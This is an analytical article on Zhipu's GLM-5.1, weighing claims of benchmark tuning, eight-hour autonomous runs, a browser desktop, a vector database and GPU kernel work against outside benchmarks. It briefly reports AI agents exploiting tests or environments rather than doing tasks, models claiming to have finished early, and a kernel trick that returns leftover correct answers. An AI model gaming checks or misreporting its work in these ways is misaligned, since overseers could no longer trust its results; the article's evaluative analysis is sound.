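Soon after the release, some programmers accused Zhipu of optimizing GLM-5.1 for benchmarks at the expense of real work. In the Hacker News discussion *GLM-5.1*, one user called it "bench maxed" and said it was worse in practice than other open models. Another found that it did worse than GLM-5 on private tests and suspected that Zhipu had traded general intelligence for coding and agent skills. Others preferred its code to that of Claude Opus or Codex.

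Gert Labs, which runs its own benchmark, made the most specific criticism. It found GLM-5.1 competitive with the best models, but more impressive when answering in one go than when working as an agent, the opposite of what Zhipu's model card suggests. Gert Labs gives models custom tools that change from task to task, and it suspected that Zhipu had trained GLM-5.1 too heavily on standard tools and benchmarks. It also suspected that the model got worse as its context filled up. The test was still in progress when Gert Labs reported these findings.

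The reruns of GPQA and AIME make it unlikely that Zhipu inflated those scores, but they can't rule out that it trained the model for those tests, because such a model would score just as well when someone else ran them. Tasks that Zhipu could not have prepared for provide more useful evidence.

The Arena votes are evidence against the charge that GLM-5.1 was tuned to benchmarks, since users write their own prompts and it still came out 91 points above GLM-5. Zhipu could have trained the model to produce the attractive results that voters like, but it could not have trained on the prompts. On EvoCode-Bench, which appeared after the weights were public, GLM-5.1 was 7.8 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, whereas it was 1.1 points ahead in Zhipu's SWE-Bench Pro table. One would expect that difference if Zhipu's table made the model look somewhat better than it was. But GLM-5.1 also beat Kimi K2.6,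 DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on EvoCode-Bench, so it does not look more tuned to benchmarks than these other Chinese models.

Specialization explains most of this better than memorized answers would. Zhipu had already trained GLM-5 extensively on tasks in the SWE-bench format. If it trained GLM-5.1 even more on such tasks, one would expect a large gain in coding votes, a one-point gain on a broad index and no gain in mathematics. The extra training would also fit Gert Labs' finding that unfamiliar tools caused trouble.

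EvoCode-Bench's scores by type of request offer another clue. When documents spelled out what to build, GLM-5.1 scored 94.4, above GPT-5.5 (75.0) and Claude Opus 4.7 (82.1). When requests were exploratory, it scored 23.3, less than half of GPT-5.5's 51.0. Each category can contain only a few tasks, but SWE-Bench Pro, with its detailed requirements and interface descriptions, is much closer to the documented requests than to the exploratory ones.

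## Eight hours of unattended work and the Linux-style desktop

Zhipu said GLM-5.1 could work on a single task for up to eight hours without human help, planning, executing and testing the work and fixing what failed. In *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, an April 8 post on the investment site Futu, the company invited readers to give the model an instruction and leave it alone for that long.

The same post concedes that the hard part is making the eighth hour productive, not keeping the model running that long. A simple program that keeps asking a model for one more improvement can run for a week. Whether the later hours improved the result matters more than the running time, but there is much less evidence about it.

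### The self-revising loop

Zhipu says the model works in a loop of experiment, analysis and optimization. The model makes a change, runs a test or benchmark, checks the results for bottlenecks, and revises its plan. When small adjustments stop helping, it is meant to abandon the approach and try a different one.

Suppose an agent has to speed up a sales report that takes ten seconds to load. It shortens a database query and gets the time down to eight seconds, but shortening the query further doesn't help. The agent then finds in the logs that the program runs the same query 500 times, so it restructures the program to run the query once.

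Zhipu says that GLM-5 and other earlier models tended to plateau early, and that it trained GLM-5.1 to get past this. Zhipu's evidence comes mainly from the vector database and GPU kernel runs, where each change produced a numerical result, unlike in the desktop run.

Some of this behavior comes from the model and some from the harness. The model chooses the next change, interprets the results and assesses whether an approach is still promising, but the harness may determine when the work ends. The Decoder reports that Zhipu's setup for the desktop run had GLM-5.1 check its work after every round and choose what to add or fix next.

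Zixuan Li, who heads Z.ai, said in a talk recorded in Conffab's *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks* that models often stop early and claim to have finished. The model cannot do this if the harness asks for another review after every round. The length of the desktop run was therefore at least partly Zhipu's choice, although the model still had to find something worth doing in each round.

The harness also almost certainly had to drop or condense much of the run's history to fit it in the model's context window of 200,000 tokens. Zhipu counted more than 1,200 steps in the desktop run, so keeping them all would have left fewer than 170 tokens per step, or about 125 words, for the model's reasoning, its code and the results of its commands.

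Zixuan Li said he did not consider a very large context window essential, because a harness can remind a model of its goal and make it reflect. For models that struggle with long tasks, he recommended using checklists, rereading the goal every few steps, checking the work after each meaningful step, and asking the model whether to continue, revise or abandon its plan. Since a good harness can improve a weak model's performance, the fair test of GLM-5.1 is to run other models in the same harness for the same time. Zhipu published such a comparison for GPU kernels, but *GLM-5.1 Open Source* has none for the desktop.

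### Running time, tool calls and task length

Coverage of GLM-5.1 often mixes up how long the model ran, how many actions it took and how hard the task was. These are separate quantities:

| Quantity | Figure for GLM-5.1 | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 8 hours in the desktop run | Chip speed, slow tests, the harness's stopping rule |
| Steps or tool calls | Over 1,200 steps in the desktop run, over 6,000 tool calls in the database run | Repeated mistakes, how much the agent does per call |
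| Human working time for tasks the model completes reliably | No METR measurement found | The choice of tasks and of the people timed |

Running time depends heavily on hardware. One of Zixuan Li's slides listed 230 tokens per second per user on Nvidia's H200 and 16,960 on Taalas's HC1 chip. At those speeds, the HC1 would need about six and a half minutes to generate text that took the H200 eight hours. Compiling and testing code would not speed up in the same way.

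Agents also differ in how long they work before stopping. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of 85 minutes re-creating existing programs and passed 65.1 percent of the tests. GPT-5.5 spent 17.5 minutes on the same kind of work, about a fifth of the time, and passed 60.5 percent.

Eight-hour runs soon stopped being exceptional. According to *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3 can keep optimizing a GPU kernel for more than 20 hours, and GPT-6 Astra can work for hours or days.

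The best-known count of tool calls comes from a post on X by Lou, a Zhipu leader, quoted by VentureBeat. Lou wrote that agents "could do about 20 steps" by the end of 2025 and that GLM-5.1 could do 1,700. The quoted post doesn't define a step, name the task or give a success rate. The maximum number of tool calls must be higher than 1,700, because the database run used more than three times as many.

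A high action count can be a bad sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80. It describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the session; one renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

Lou suggested that autonomous work time might be the most important curve in AI after scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. In his talk, however, Zixuan Li listed "the longer, the stronger" among the misconceptions about long tasks and asked why a model should need 800 rounds if it could finish in three.

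### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

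1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using a geometric mean so that one very slow attempt counts for less. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. The AI agent makes six independent attempts at each task.
3. Reviewers look for attempts that exploited a flaw in the task instead of solving it.
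4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the time at which that chance is 50 percent.

If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 1. It has a 50 percent chance on an eight-hour task, an 80 percent chance on a two-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 32-hour task. A person who wanted to leave it unattended and usually find the work done would have to keep to tasks of about two hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes the large gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons in METR's results.

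METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might take two hours to finish a task that takes a person eight. A model could also run for eight hours on something a person would finish in one.

Zhipu's *GLM-5.1 Open Source* states that, by the criteria of METR's leaderboard, GLM-5.1 was the only open-source model able to work continuously for eight hours, and one of few models of any kind, besides Claude Opus 4.6, that could. METR's criteria do not measure continuous work, and its list of updates up to May 8, 2026 includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but no GLM model. *louismegatron's Shortform* noted that the data for METR's current set of tasks contained no Chinese models.

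No later METR result for GLM-5.1 has turned up. METR skips some releases because it has limited capacity, so the missing result isn't evidence that the model did badly. But Zhipu's comparison still has no measurement to support it.

In his talk, Zixuan Li correctly described METR's measure as human working time, but argued that time is a poor measure for AI because some chips are much faster than others. That is a good objection to Zhipu's own eight-hour figure but not to METR's, since a faster chip doesn't change how long a person needs. His stronger objection concerned a METR task, rated at eight hours, that asks for a trading program to run 30 times faster. Doubling the speed might take an engineer very little work, and making it 100 times faster might be impossible, so the length of the task depends on an arbitrary threshold. He preferred to ask for as much improvement as possible and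 see how far the model gets.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the human time rises from two to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

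### The desktop run

Zhipu chose the desktop as an example of a task with a subjective goal. Quality depends on how complete the system is, how consistent it looks and how well it responds to the user, and there is no single number to improve. The prompt on Zixuan Li's slide was "Build a web-based Linux replica with 50+ fully functional apps." He said the model could choose which 50.

According to The Decoder, GLM-5.1 had no starter code and got no further instructions during the run. *GLM-5.1 Open Source* says that someone drew up an "architecture blueprint" during the day and handed it to the model before going to bed. The two accounts are compatible, since a blueprint is not code. But the model deserves more credit for the planning if the blueprint only gave general aims than if it detailed the windows, files and applications, which would have settled the hardest decisions in advance.

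The first meaningful result appeared after 20 minutes. Zhipu said most models stop at about that stage, with a taskbar and a few placeholder windows. GLM-5.1 kept reviewing its work, adding functions and correcting the appearance and behavior of the windows. It took more than 1,200 steps in eight hours. Zhipu said that nobody tested or reviewed the code during the run, and that the model wrote and passed some regression tests, which check that new changes have not broken older functions.

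By the end, the desktop had a window manager, a status bar and applications including a file browser, a terminal, a text editor, a system monitor, a calculator and a collection of games. Zhipu also listed a VPN manager, support for Chinese fonts and a 4.8-megabyte supporting file. Zixuan Li's slide gives "50+" completed applications and a "cumulative coding time" of eight hours. Cumulative time may not be continuous, although the April post describes the run as a single overnight session.

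The model went through 655 iterations in the vector database run. TechBriefly mistakenly attributed them to the desktop build, probably because Zhipu had described the two runs in neighboring sentences.

Zhipu estimated that the desktop was worth a week's work by four developers. At 40 hours each, that is 160 hours, or roughly one person's working month. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extended METR's recent trend and found that the best agents would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks around September 2027. The desktop is poor evidence that GLM-5.1 reached that rate 17 months early, because Zhipu gave no timings of developers building the same thing and one success gives little information about how often the model would succeed.

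Building fifty applications may also not count as one long task by METR's definition. METR counts 1,000 consecutive one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could easily divide the work. Much of the desktop can be divided the same way. The calculator doesn't depend on the games, and an agent can build either without remembering how it built the other, as long as both fit the window manager. Keeping the whole desktop consistent for eight hours is still an achievement, but it is easier than debugging one complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault.

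### A desktop inside a web page

GLM-5.1 built a web application that looks and behaves somewhat like a Linux desktop inside a browser. The main objection to Zhipu's description is that it calls this a "Linux desktop system", when Linux is an operating system whose core controls the processor, memory, files and devices. The application relies on the browser and the real operating system underneath for the difficult work.

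A user in the Hacker News discussion *GLM-5.1* called the description disingenuous for this reason. The user suspected that the "Browser" and many of the other applications were just frames displaying existing web pages, since writing a real browser is an enormous job. This was a guess, but the number of applications isn't enough to refute it, because a terminal that recognizes only a few typed commands counts as one application, just as a terminal connected to a working system does.

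Web desktops also existed long before GLM-5.1. Willison's *WebAssembly in my Browser Desktop Environment* described daedalOS, a Windows-style desktop that the programmer Dustin Brett built to run in a browser. It includes video-conversion software and emulators that can run Doom and real Windows programs such as Notepad++. GLM-5.1's training data may well have included code for such projects, which would make the design less original, though not the work of assembling it.

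Zhipu published no numerical score for the desktop. Zixuan Li said the company evaluates such work with vision models and with agents that click through every application to check whether it meets the requirements, so Zhipu could have reported how many applications passed. The company acknowledged that this run had the weakest feedback of the three showcase runs. A model that reviews its own work can miss the same fault in every round, and Zhipu listed reliable self-assessment among the problems it had yet to solve.

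Tabbit's *GLM-5.1* notes that Zhipu did not fully disclose the prompts, records of tool use, failures and costs of its showcase runs. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether the desktop was a typical result or the best of many attempts. One Hacker News user asked Zhipu to share the harness.

The quality of the code is also unknown, and a demonstration that looks impressive on screen can still be hard for programmers to change later. The Decoder recalled an experiment from early 2026 in which Cursor, a maker of coding tools, had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents spend a week building a web browser. They wrote more than three million lines of code, but the Software Improvement Group ranked the result among the worst five percent of systems it had evaluated and found it almost impossible to maintain.

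### Long sessions outside Zhipu

Early outside evidence on long sessions was mixed. Gert Labs found GLM-5.1 better at answering in one go than at working as an agent, and partly blamed "context rot", the tendency of a model to get worse as its context fills up. It said users already complained of this often, but it had not yet finished developing a way to measure it.

A user of the OpenCode harness reported that GLM-5.1 was likely to produce gibberish once the context passed 128,000 tokens, and that condensing the history fixed the problem. Another user said the model sometimes became incoherent in long contexts, but that they had also run several sessions past 200,000 tokens without trouble. In VentureBeat's report, one user said the model had cut a week of work on a machine-learning program to two days, and another said they felt confident trusting it with complex projects.

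These anecdotes are weak evidence for or against the model. People are more likely to write about a remarkable success or failure than about an ordinary session. They rarely give the full prompt, and they may have used different hosts, harnesses or compressed versions of the weights. Many of the Hacker News comments appeared within hours of the release, and one reader asked whether the others had used the model long enough to judge it. Still, the complaints fit Zhipu's finding that GLM-5's accuracy on web research fell substantially beyond about 100,000 tokens.

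Some of the garbled text came from Zhipu's servers, not the model. openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarizes the company's investigation into GLM-5 models that produced nonsense, repetition and rare characters during coding work. Zhipu could not reproduce the faults under normal conditions, but they appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests when it simulated heavy traffic. One bug caused the system to reuse memory that held a session's attention records before another part of the system had finished writing to it. Another caused the model to start reading records before they had fully loaded.

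Even a rate this low matters in a long run. If each of 1,200 steps is a separate request and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one garbled response is between 30 and 45 percent. The agent may recover, or it may save the garbled text to a file and build on it. Zhipu fixed both bugs, but the bugs may not explain every complaint, because some users may have run the model on other companies' servers.

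Two later benchmarks tested GLM-5.1 on long tasks under controlled conditions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave 17 models 46 tasks, such as reproducing experiments, repairing data pipelines and playing extended games. Each task has several parts with scores r between 0 and 1 and weights w, and the overall result is their weighted average:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

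A model solves a task if R reaches 0.95. GLM-5.1 solved two of the 46 tasks (4.3 percent), the same number as Gemini 3.1 Pro and one more than GPT-5.4. The best model, Grok 4.5, solved 13. These numbers are too small to rank GLM-5.1 against its closest rivals, but they show that it usually failed to finish demanding work within the 90-minute limit. They don't show how it would have done with the full eight hours that Zhipu claims it can work.

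Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) allowed much more time in *SWE-Marathon*, setting limits of two to ten hours for its 20 tasks. They estimated that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task. GLM-5.1 attempted every task five times in the Terminus-2 harness. None of the 13 combinations of model and harness succeeded in more than 30 percent of its attempts, so GLM-5.1 failed at least 70 of its 100. Across all the models, agents often failed because they checked their work poorly, declared a task impossible or stopped too early. In 13.8 percent of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the test or its environment instead of doing the work.

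Five of the tasks resemble Zhipu's desktop, because the agent has to build a working copy of a well-known product. For the copy of the office chat service Slack, the hidden tests include 129 checks of the programming interface, 11 of a connection to an older chat system and three of recovery after a crash. An AI agent then uses the finished application on screen and grades its appearance and behavior. The final score is the lower of the two results, so an attractive interface cannot make up for functions that don't work.

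## The vector database run

Unlike the desktop run, Zhipu's vector database run had a single number to improve. GLM-5.1 had to write a program that answers as many search queries per second as possible without becoming too inaccurate. Zhipu reports that the program reached about 21,500 queries per second, roughly six times the previous record, which Claude Opus 4.6 set under much tighter limits.

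### The task

A vector is a list of numbers that represents an item such as a photo or a paragraph, and similar items have similar lists. A vector database stores many vectors and finds the ones closest to a query. A shop can use one to find shoes that look like those in a customer's photo, and a chatbot can use one to find documents related to a question. In *Survey of vector database management systems*, Pan, Wang and Li (2024) counted more than 20 commercial systems, all produced within the previous five years, and named large language models as a main reason for the growth.

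The test, VectorDBBench, is an open-source coding challenge. The model starts with a skeleton program written in Rust that defines the database's web interface but leaves the functions behind it empty. The model has to fill in those functions, compile and test the program, and profile it to measure where it spends its time. Zilliz's *Announcing VDBBench 1.0* describes a different, similarly named tool that compares finished products such as Milvus and Pinecone.

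The program then has to search SIFT-1M, a standard set of one million vectors. Each vector consists of 128 numbers describing a small patch of an image. The distance between a query q and a stored vector x is given by

distance² = (q₁ − x₁)² + (q₂ − x₂)² + … + (q₁₂₈ − x₁₂₈)²

The only sure way to find the nearest vectors is to compare each query with all one million. Faster programs skip most of the vectors and occasionally miss a close one. Recall is the share of the true nearest neighbors that a program returns, and the challenge requires at least 95 percent.

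Suppose a program answers two queries, each asking for the ten nearest vectors. It returns all ten for the first query, and nine of the ten plus the eleventh-nearest for the second. Its recall is 100 percent on the first and 90 percent on the second, so the average is 95 percent, just enough to qualify. The eleventh vector counts as a miss even if it is almost as close as the one it replaced. Without the 95 percent minimum, a program could win by instantly returning any ten vectors.

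### The change of rules

The standard challenge allows 50 turns of tool use. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result under that limit, 3,547 queries per second. Lushbinary's *How GLM-5.1 Ran 6,000+ Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Zhipu wanted to find out whether the limit was holding models back or they could find no further improvements.

Zhipu therefore removed the limit for GLM-5.1 and ran it in an outer loop. In each iteration, the model could make unlimited tool calls before submitting a version for measurement, and it chose when to submit and what to try next. The harness also changed. Lushbinary calls the new one the Claude Code framework, while a summary of Zhipu's release post, *GLM-5.1*, describes it only as inspired by Claude Code.

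GLM-5.1 made more than 6,000 tool calls over its 655 iterations. The standard allowance is 50 turns, so if a turn is one tool call, the run used at least 120 times that allowance. At the run's average of about nine calls per iteration, 50 calls would have covered only five or six iterations. *Z.AI Gears GLM-5.1 for Long-Running Agentic Work* gives the standard limit as 50 iterations, which makes the difference look much smaller than it was.

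I found no running time for the database run, but it probably took more than eight hours. Eight hours would have allowed an average of 44 seconds per iteration for about nine tool calls, including compiling the program, preparing a million vectors for search and running the benchmark.

### The six structural changes

Lushbinary lists six changes of design and the speed after each one:

| Change | Queries per second | Gain over the previous row |
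|---|---|---|
| Search a few clusters, with 16-bit vectors (around iteration 90) | 6,400 | |
| Use one thread per query | 10,400 | 63% |
| Score at 8 bits, then rerank at 16 bits (around iteration 240) | 13,400 | 29% |
| Rerank fewer candidates | 15,500 | 16% |
| Choose clusters in two steps | 18,400 | 19% |
| Choose clusters with 8-bit arithmetic and skip poor ones | 21,500 | 17% |

**Clusters and 16-bit vectors.** Until about iteration 90, GLM-5.1's program compared each query with the whole collection. It then switched to an inverted file index (IVF), which sorts the vectors into clusters in advance and stores the center of each. For each query, the program finds the nearest centers and searches only those clusters. It can miss a neighbor that lies just across the border in a cluster it didn't search. Searching more clusters raises recall but takes longer. GLM-5.1 also cut each vector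 from 512 to 256 bytes by storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32. This speeds up the search because the processor often spends more time waiting for vectors from memory than calculating distances.

The program had been running many queries at once while also splitting each query among several threads, the streams of work that a processor can run in parallel. When a query takes only a fraction of a millisecond, handing out the pieces and collecting the results can take as long as the search itself. GLM-5.1 gave each query a single thread and ran many queries side by side. This change alone raised throughput by 63 percent, without any improvement to the search method.

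**Rough scoring and reranking.** In the third design, the program scores all the vectors in the chosen clusters using 8-bit copies of 128 bytes each. It keeps a shortlist and recalculates those distances at 16 bits to get the final order. The rough scores only need to be accurate enough to get the true neighbors onto the shortlist. GLM-5.1 later shortened the list, so the program had fewer distances to recalculate.

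**Faster choice of clusters.** By this point, choosing clusters took a larger share of the remaining time. GLM-5.1 grouped the clusters into super-clusters, so the program could pick the promising super-clusters first and compare the query only with the centers inside them. Lushbinary says the program expanded only the top 33 super-clusters. In the last change, the program compared the query with the centers using 8-bit numbers and VNNI, a set of processor instructions for multiplying and adding small integers. One VNNI instruction can handle 64 pairs of 8-bit numbers, while the usual 32-bit instruction of the same width handles 16 pairs. The program also began skipping clusters that were unlikely to contain a good match.

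Zhipu has not published most of the settings, but round numbers show how much work each method saves. Suppose there are 4,000 clusters of 250 vectors each and the program opens 40 of them. It computes 4,000 distances to the centers and 10,000 to vectors, or 14,000 in all. Suppose also that the first shortlist has 1,000 vectors and the later one 300, that super-clusters cut the number of centers checked to 850 (including the super-clusters' own), and that the last version skips ten of the 40 clusters:

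| Method | Distances per query | Data read per query |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan at 32 bits | 1,000,000 | 512 MB |
| Clusters at 16 bits | 14,000 | 3.6 MB |
| 8-bit scoring, 1,000 reranked | 15,000 | 2.6 MB |
| 8-bit scoring, 300 reranked | 14,300 | 2.4 MB |
| With super-clusters | 11,150 | 1.6 MB |
| With 8-bit routing and skipped clusters | 8,650 | 1.1 MB |

Reranking computes slightly more distances but still saves time, because most of them use smaller vectors. The table omits the one-thread change because it affects neither column.

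### The staircase

Zhipu described the progress curve as a staircase, with "periods of incremental tuning within a fixed strategy" between jumps to a new design. The flat stretches come from diminishing returns. Suppose a query takes 100 microseconds, with 70 for scoring vectors, 20 for choosing clusters and 10 for everything else. Choosing clusters twice as fast saves 10 percent of the total. If a new design cuts scoring to 20 microseconds, the whole query takes 50, and the same improvement saves 20 percent. An optimization that would help little early in the run can therefore help more later, which may be why GLM-5.1 left the super-clusters until near the end.

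Zhipu's chart uses red crosses to mark the iterations that fell below 95 percent recall, and Lushbinary notes that they cluster around the six design changes. According to VentureBeat, GLM-5.1 diagnosed these failures and adjusted its parameters to recover the lost accuracy. For example, if rough scoring drops a true neighbor from the shortlist, a longer shortlist can bring it back, though it slows the search.

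Lushbinary may be too generous in calling this willingness to break the rule for a while "genuine engineering judgment", since anyone who tries faster approximations will sometimes overshoot. The better evidence of judgment is that the jumps came with sensible design changes, each aimed at a real bottleneck, and that GLM-5.1 was still finding them after hundreds of iterations. The staircase shape isn't strong evidence of planning, because a graph of the best result so far rises in steps even when the search is random.

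GLM-5.1 made the first of these changes, searching by cluster, only after about 90 iterations, or roughly 800 tool calls at its average rate. Cluster search is a textbook method for this problem, and a specialist would probably have started with it or something better. The Decoder reports that Zhipu listed recognizing dead ends sooner among the problems still to solve.

### Six times and 6.9 times

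The "six times" figure is 21,500 divided by Claude's 3,547, or 6.06. It compares an unlimited run of GLM-5.1 with a 50-turn session of Claude, so it reflects both any difference between the models and the effect of at least 120 times as many tool calls. BestHub's *GLM‑5.1 Outperforms Claude Opus in Benchmarks* obscures this with a caption that describes the run as going from 3,500 to 21,500, as if Claude's record were GLM-5.1's starting point.

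No result has turned up for Claude or any other rival with the same unlimited budget. There is also no published 50-turn score for GLM-5.1, which would allow a fair comparison too. Nor is there a figure for GLM-5 in the new loop, which would test Zhipu's claim that the older model stalls even with more time. With an unlimited budget, Claude might have stalled at 4,000 queries per second or passed 21,500. In the GPU kernel run, where Zhipu published results for both Claude and GLM-5.1 with up to 1,200 tool calls, Claude did better.

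Zhipu has also given the gain as 6.9 times the speed of the "initial production version", which implies a starting speed of about 3,100 queries per second. The two figures therefore compare the same final result with different baselines. The second baseline is presumably an early working version of GLM-5.1's own program. If so, the model started about 12 percent below Claude's record, and the 6.9 figure measures only its improvement during the run.

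A starting speed of 3,100 queries per second is hard to reconcile with the description of the first design as a full scan. Reading all 512 megabytes separately for each query would require about 1.6 terabytes per second, more than an ordinary server's memory can deliver. The early program may have compared each vector with many queries at once, or it may not have been a plain full scan.

The first design may have been better than it sounds. That would also explain why switching to clusters only about doubled the speed, even though it cuts the number of distances by a factor of 71 in the example above. Coordinating threads could also have used up much of the benefit, since GLM-5.1 gained another 63 percent in speed when it fixed that problem.

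### Tuning to one dataset

GLM-5.1 tested its program on SIFT-1M hundreds of times and kept what worked there. The choice of 33 regions looks like a result of this process. It kept recall above 95 percent on these vectors, but might be too low or higher than necessary for others.

The danger is less that the program fits the particular test queries. SIFT-1M comes with 10,000 of them, and if the challenge uses them all, luck can change the average recall by only a small fraction of a percentage point. A program could in principle recognize the queries and return stored answers, but the changes Zhipu described are all legitimate ways to speed up a search. (VentureBeat mentions an independent audit for such exploits only in the kernel run.)

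A larger problem is that SIFT-1M is unusually easy to compress. Its vectors contain only whole numbers from 0 to 255, which fit into 8 bits exactly. Most modern vectors contain fractions, and rounding them to 8 bits loses some information. GLM-5.1 may even have missed a shortcut, because exact 8-bit distances would make reranking at 16 bits unnecessary.

The vectors are also small by current standards. Zilliz calls SIFT a legacy dataset and says modern vectors usually have 768 to 3,072 numbers, six to 24 times as many as SIFT's. At 8 bits per number, all of SIFT-1M takes up 128 megabytes, some or all of which can fit in the fast cache of a large server processor. A million vectors of 1,536 numbers would take up 1.5 gigabytes, so the program would have to wait for main memory much more often. Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues (2025) argued in *VIBE* that the datasets in existing benchmarks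 no longer represent how people use this kind of search, so they proposed a new collection.

The challenge also doesn't test much of what a database does. Zilliz's tool measures how speed falls when search results must also meet conditions such as a price range, and how recall changes as new data arrives. GLM-5.1's program only had to be fast and accurate on a fixed collection, so a good score doesn't mean it's ready for business use.

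### Comparison with expert-written libraries

The techniques GLM-5.1 used were already well established. Zvec (2026), the developer of a vector search library, describes its own combinations of clusters, compressed vectors and reranking. GLM-5.1 did real engineering work in choosing, writing and tuning a suitable combination, but none of the six changes appears to be a new method.

The closest published comparison is bledden's *341x Faster*, which describes 11 optimizations that raised the speed of the developer's own Rust vector database from 52 to 17,746 queries per second on the same dataset. The developer projects that this would put the database in the top seven on ANN-Benchmarks, a public comparison of search methods. The database uses HNSW, which links each vector to some of its neighbors and follows the links toward the query. This method often needs only hundreds or a few thousand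 distance calculations per query. Zhipu's list of changes doesn't include a switch to such a method.

GLM-5.1's 21,500 is higher than 17,746, but the two were probably measured under very different conditions. ANN-Benchmarks normally restricts each method to one processor core, while GLM-5.1's program answered many queries in parallel. On a machine with 16 cores, for instance, 21,500 would be only about 1,340 per core. But GLM-5.1's program also received queries and returned answers through a web interface, which takes longer than calling a library directly. Recall differed too, with the early versions of bledden's program reaching 99 percent or more, and the last few percentage points of recall usually take much more computation.

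bledden's 341-fold gain also shows how much a speedup depends on the starting point. The developer's first improvement, replacing a slow way of looking up vectors with plain numbered positions, made the program 12.5 times faster, about twice GLM-5.1's gain over its entire run.

Zvec's tests come closer to a fair comparison because the company ran its library and its rivals on the same machine, with eight threads and the same level of recall. One of its cluster-based indexes handled 3.2 to 4.8 times as many queries as Faiss, a widely used search library from Meta. On one dataset, a graph-based index was 5.9 to 16 times as fast as the equivalent in Elasticsearch, a commercial search engine. So a sixfold difference between two programs is not unusual in this field, even when experts wrote both. Judging how good GLM-5.1's program is would require putting Faiss behind the same web interface and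 running both on one machine, and no such test has turned up.

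## The GPU kernel run

Zhipu gave GLM-5.1 and its rivals the same number of turns in the GPU kernel run, unlike in the database run. GLM-5.1 rewrote 50 neural networks to run, on average, 3.6 times as fast as in ordinary PyTorch, a standard library for building them. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2 times. GLM-5 reached 2.6 times and stopped improving much earlier.

### GPU kernels and memory traffic

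A GPU is a processor that does thousands of calculations at once, and a GPU kernel is a program that runs on it. (Operating system kernels, such as Linux, are unrelated.) A neural network is a long series of operations, such as multiplying matrices or replacing negative numbers with zero, and PyTorch normally launches at least one kernel for each operation.

Every kernel reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back. For simple operations, this takes much longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading and writing an array of a billion four-byte numbers once takes about 2.4 milliseconds. Running seven operations in seven separate kernels takes about 17 milliseconds. A single kernel that reads each number once, performs all seven operations on the chip and writes only the final result takes about 2.4 milliseconds.

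Merging operations this way is called fusion. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with GELU, a function common in language models. PyTorch ran the reference version as seven kernels. GPT-5.5 fused them into one, which was 8.5 times as fast and used about half the memory.

Fusion helps less with large matrix multiplications, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, calculates the minimum times for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the memory traffic at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can do both at the same time, so cutting the traffic further would save no time. The same calculation exposes false results, because a kernel that seems to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds can't be doing all the work.

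### KernelBench Level 3

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 250 such problems. Level 1 has 100 single operations and Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations. Level 3, which Zhipu used, has 50 complete network architectures, including the image classifier AlexNet and MiniGPT, a small language model.

Each problem consists of a reference program in PyTorch and a function that generates inputs of a fixed size. The agent writes a replacement program, choosing which operations to rewrite. In the original procedure, the evaluators compare the two programs' outputs on five random inputs, then time each program 100 times. The speedup is the reference's average time divided by the replacement's, so halving the time gives a speedup of 2×.

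The reference runs in PyTorch's default "eager" mode, which executes each operation as it comes up. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, examines the network in advance and fuses operations according to fixed rules. The compiler is the more demanding baseline, since a programmer can use it without writing any kernels.

VentureBeat reports that in Zhipu's run, each problem had its own isolated container with one H100, and the agent could take up to 1,200 turns of tool use. The evaluators ran the reference and the replacement in separate GPU contexts. This presumably guards against a known trick, in which a program computes nothing and returns memory that still holds the reference's correct answer.

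The budget was far larger than in the original experiments, where models got at most ten rounds of feedback. Ouyang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 beat eager PyTorch on only 2 percent of Level 3 problems in one attempt, but on 18 percent after ten rounds.

### Results and progress curves

These are the average speedups over eager PyTorch. The compiler's figures come from Lushbinary's *GLM-5.1 for GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026), and the hosting company Novita AI reports the same figures.

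| Method | Speedup | Progress over 1,200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| torch.compile, default setting | 1.15× | |
| torch.compile, strongest setting | 1.49× | |
| GLM-5 | 2.6× | Rose quickly, then flattened early |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.8× | Flattened somewhat later than GLM-5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.6× | Still improving after 1,000 turns |
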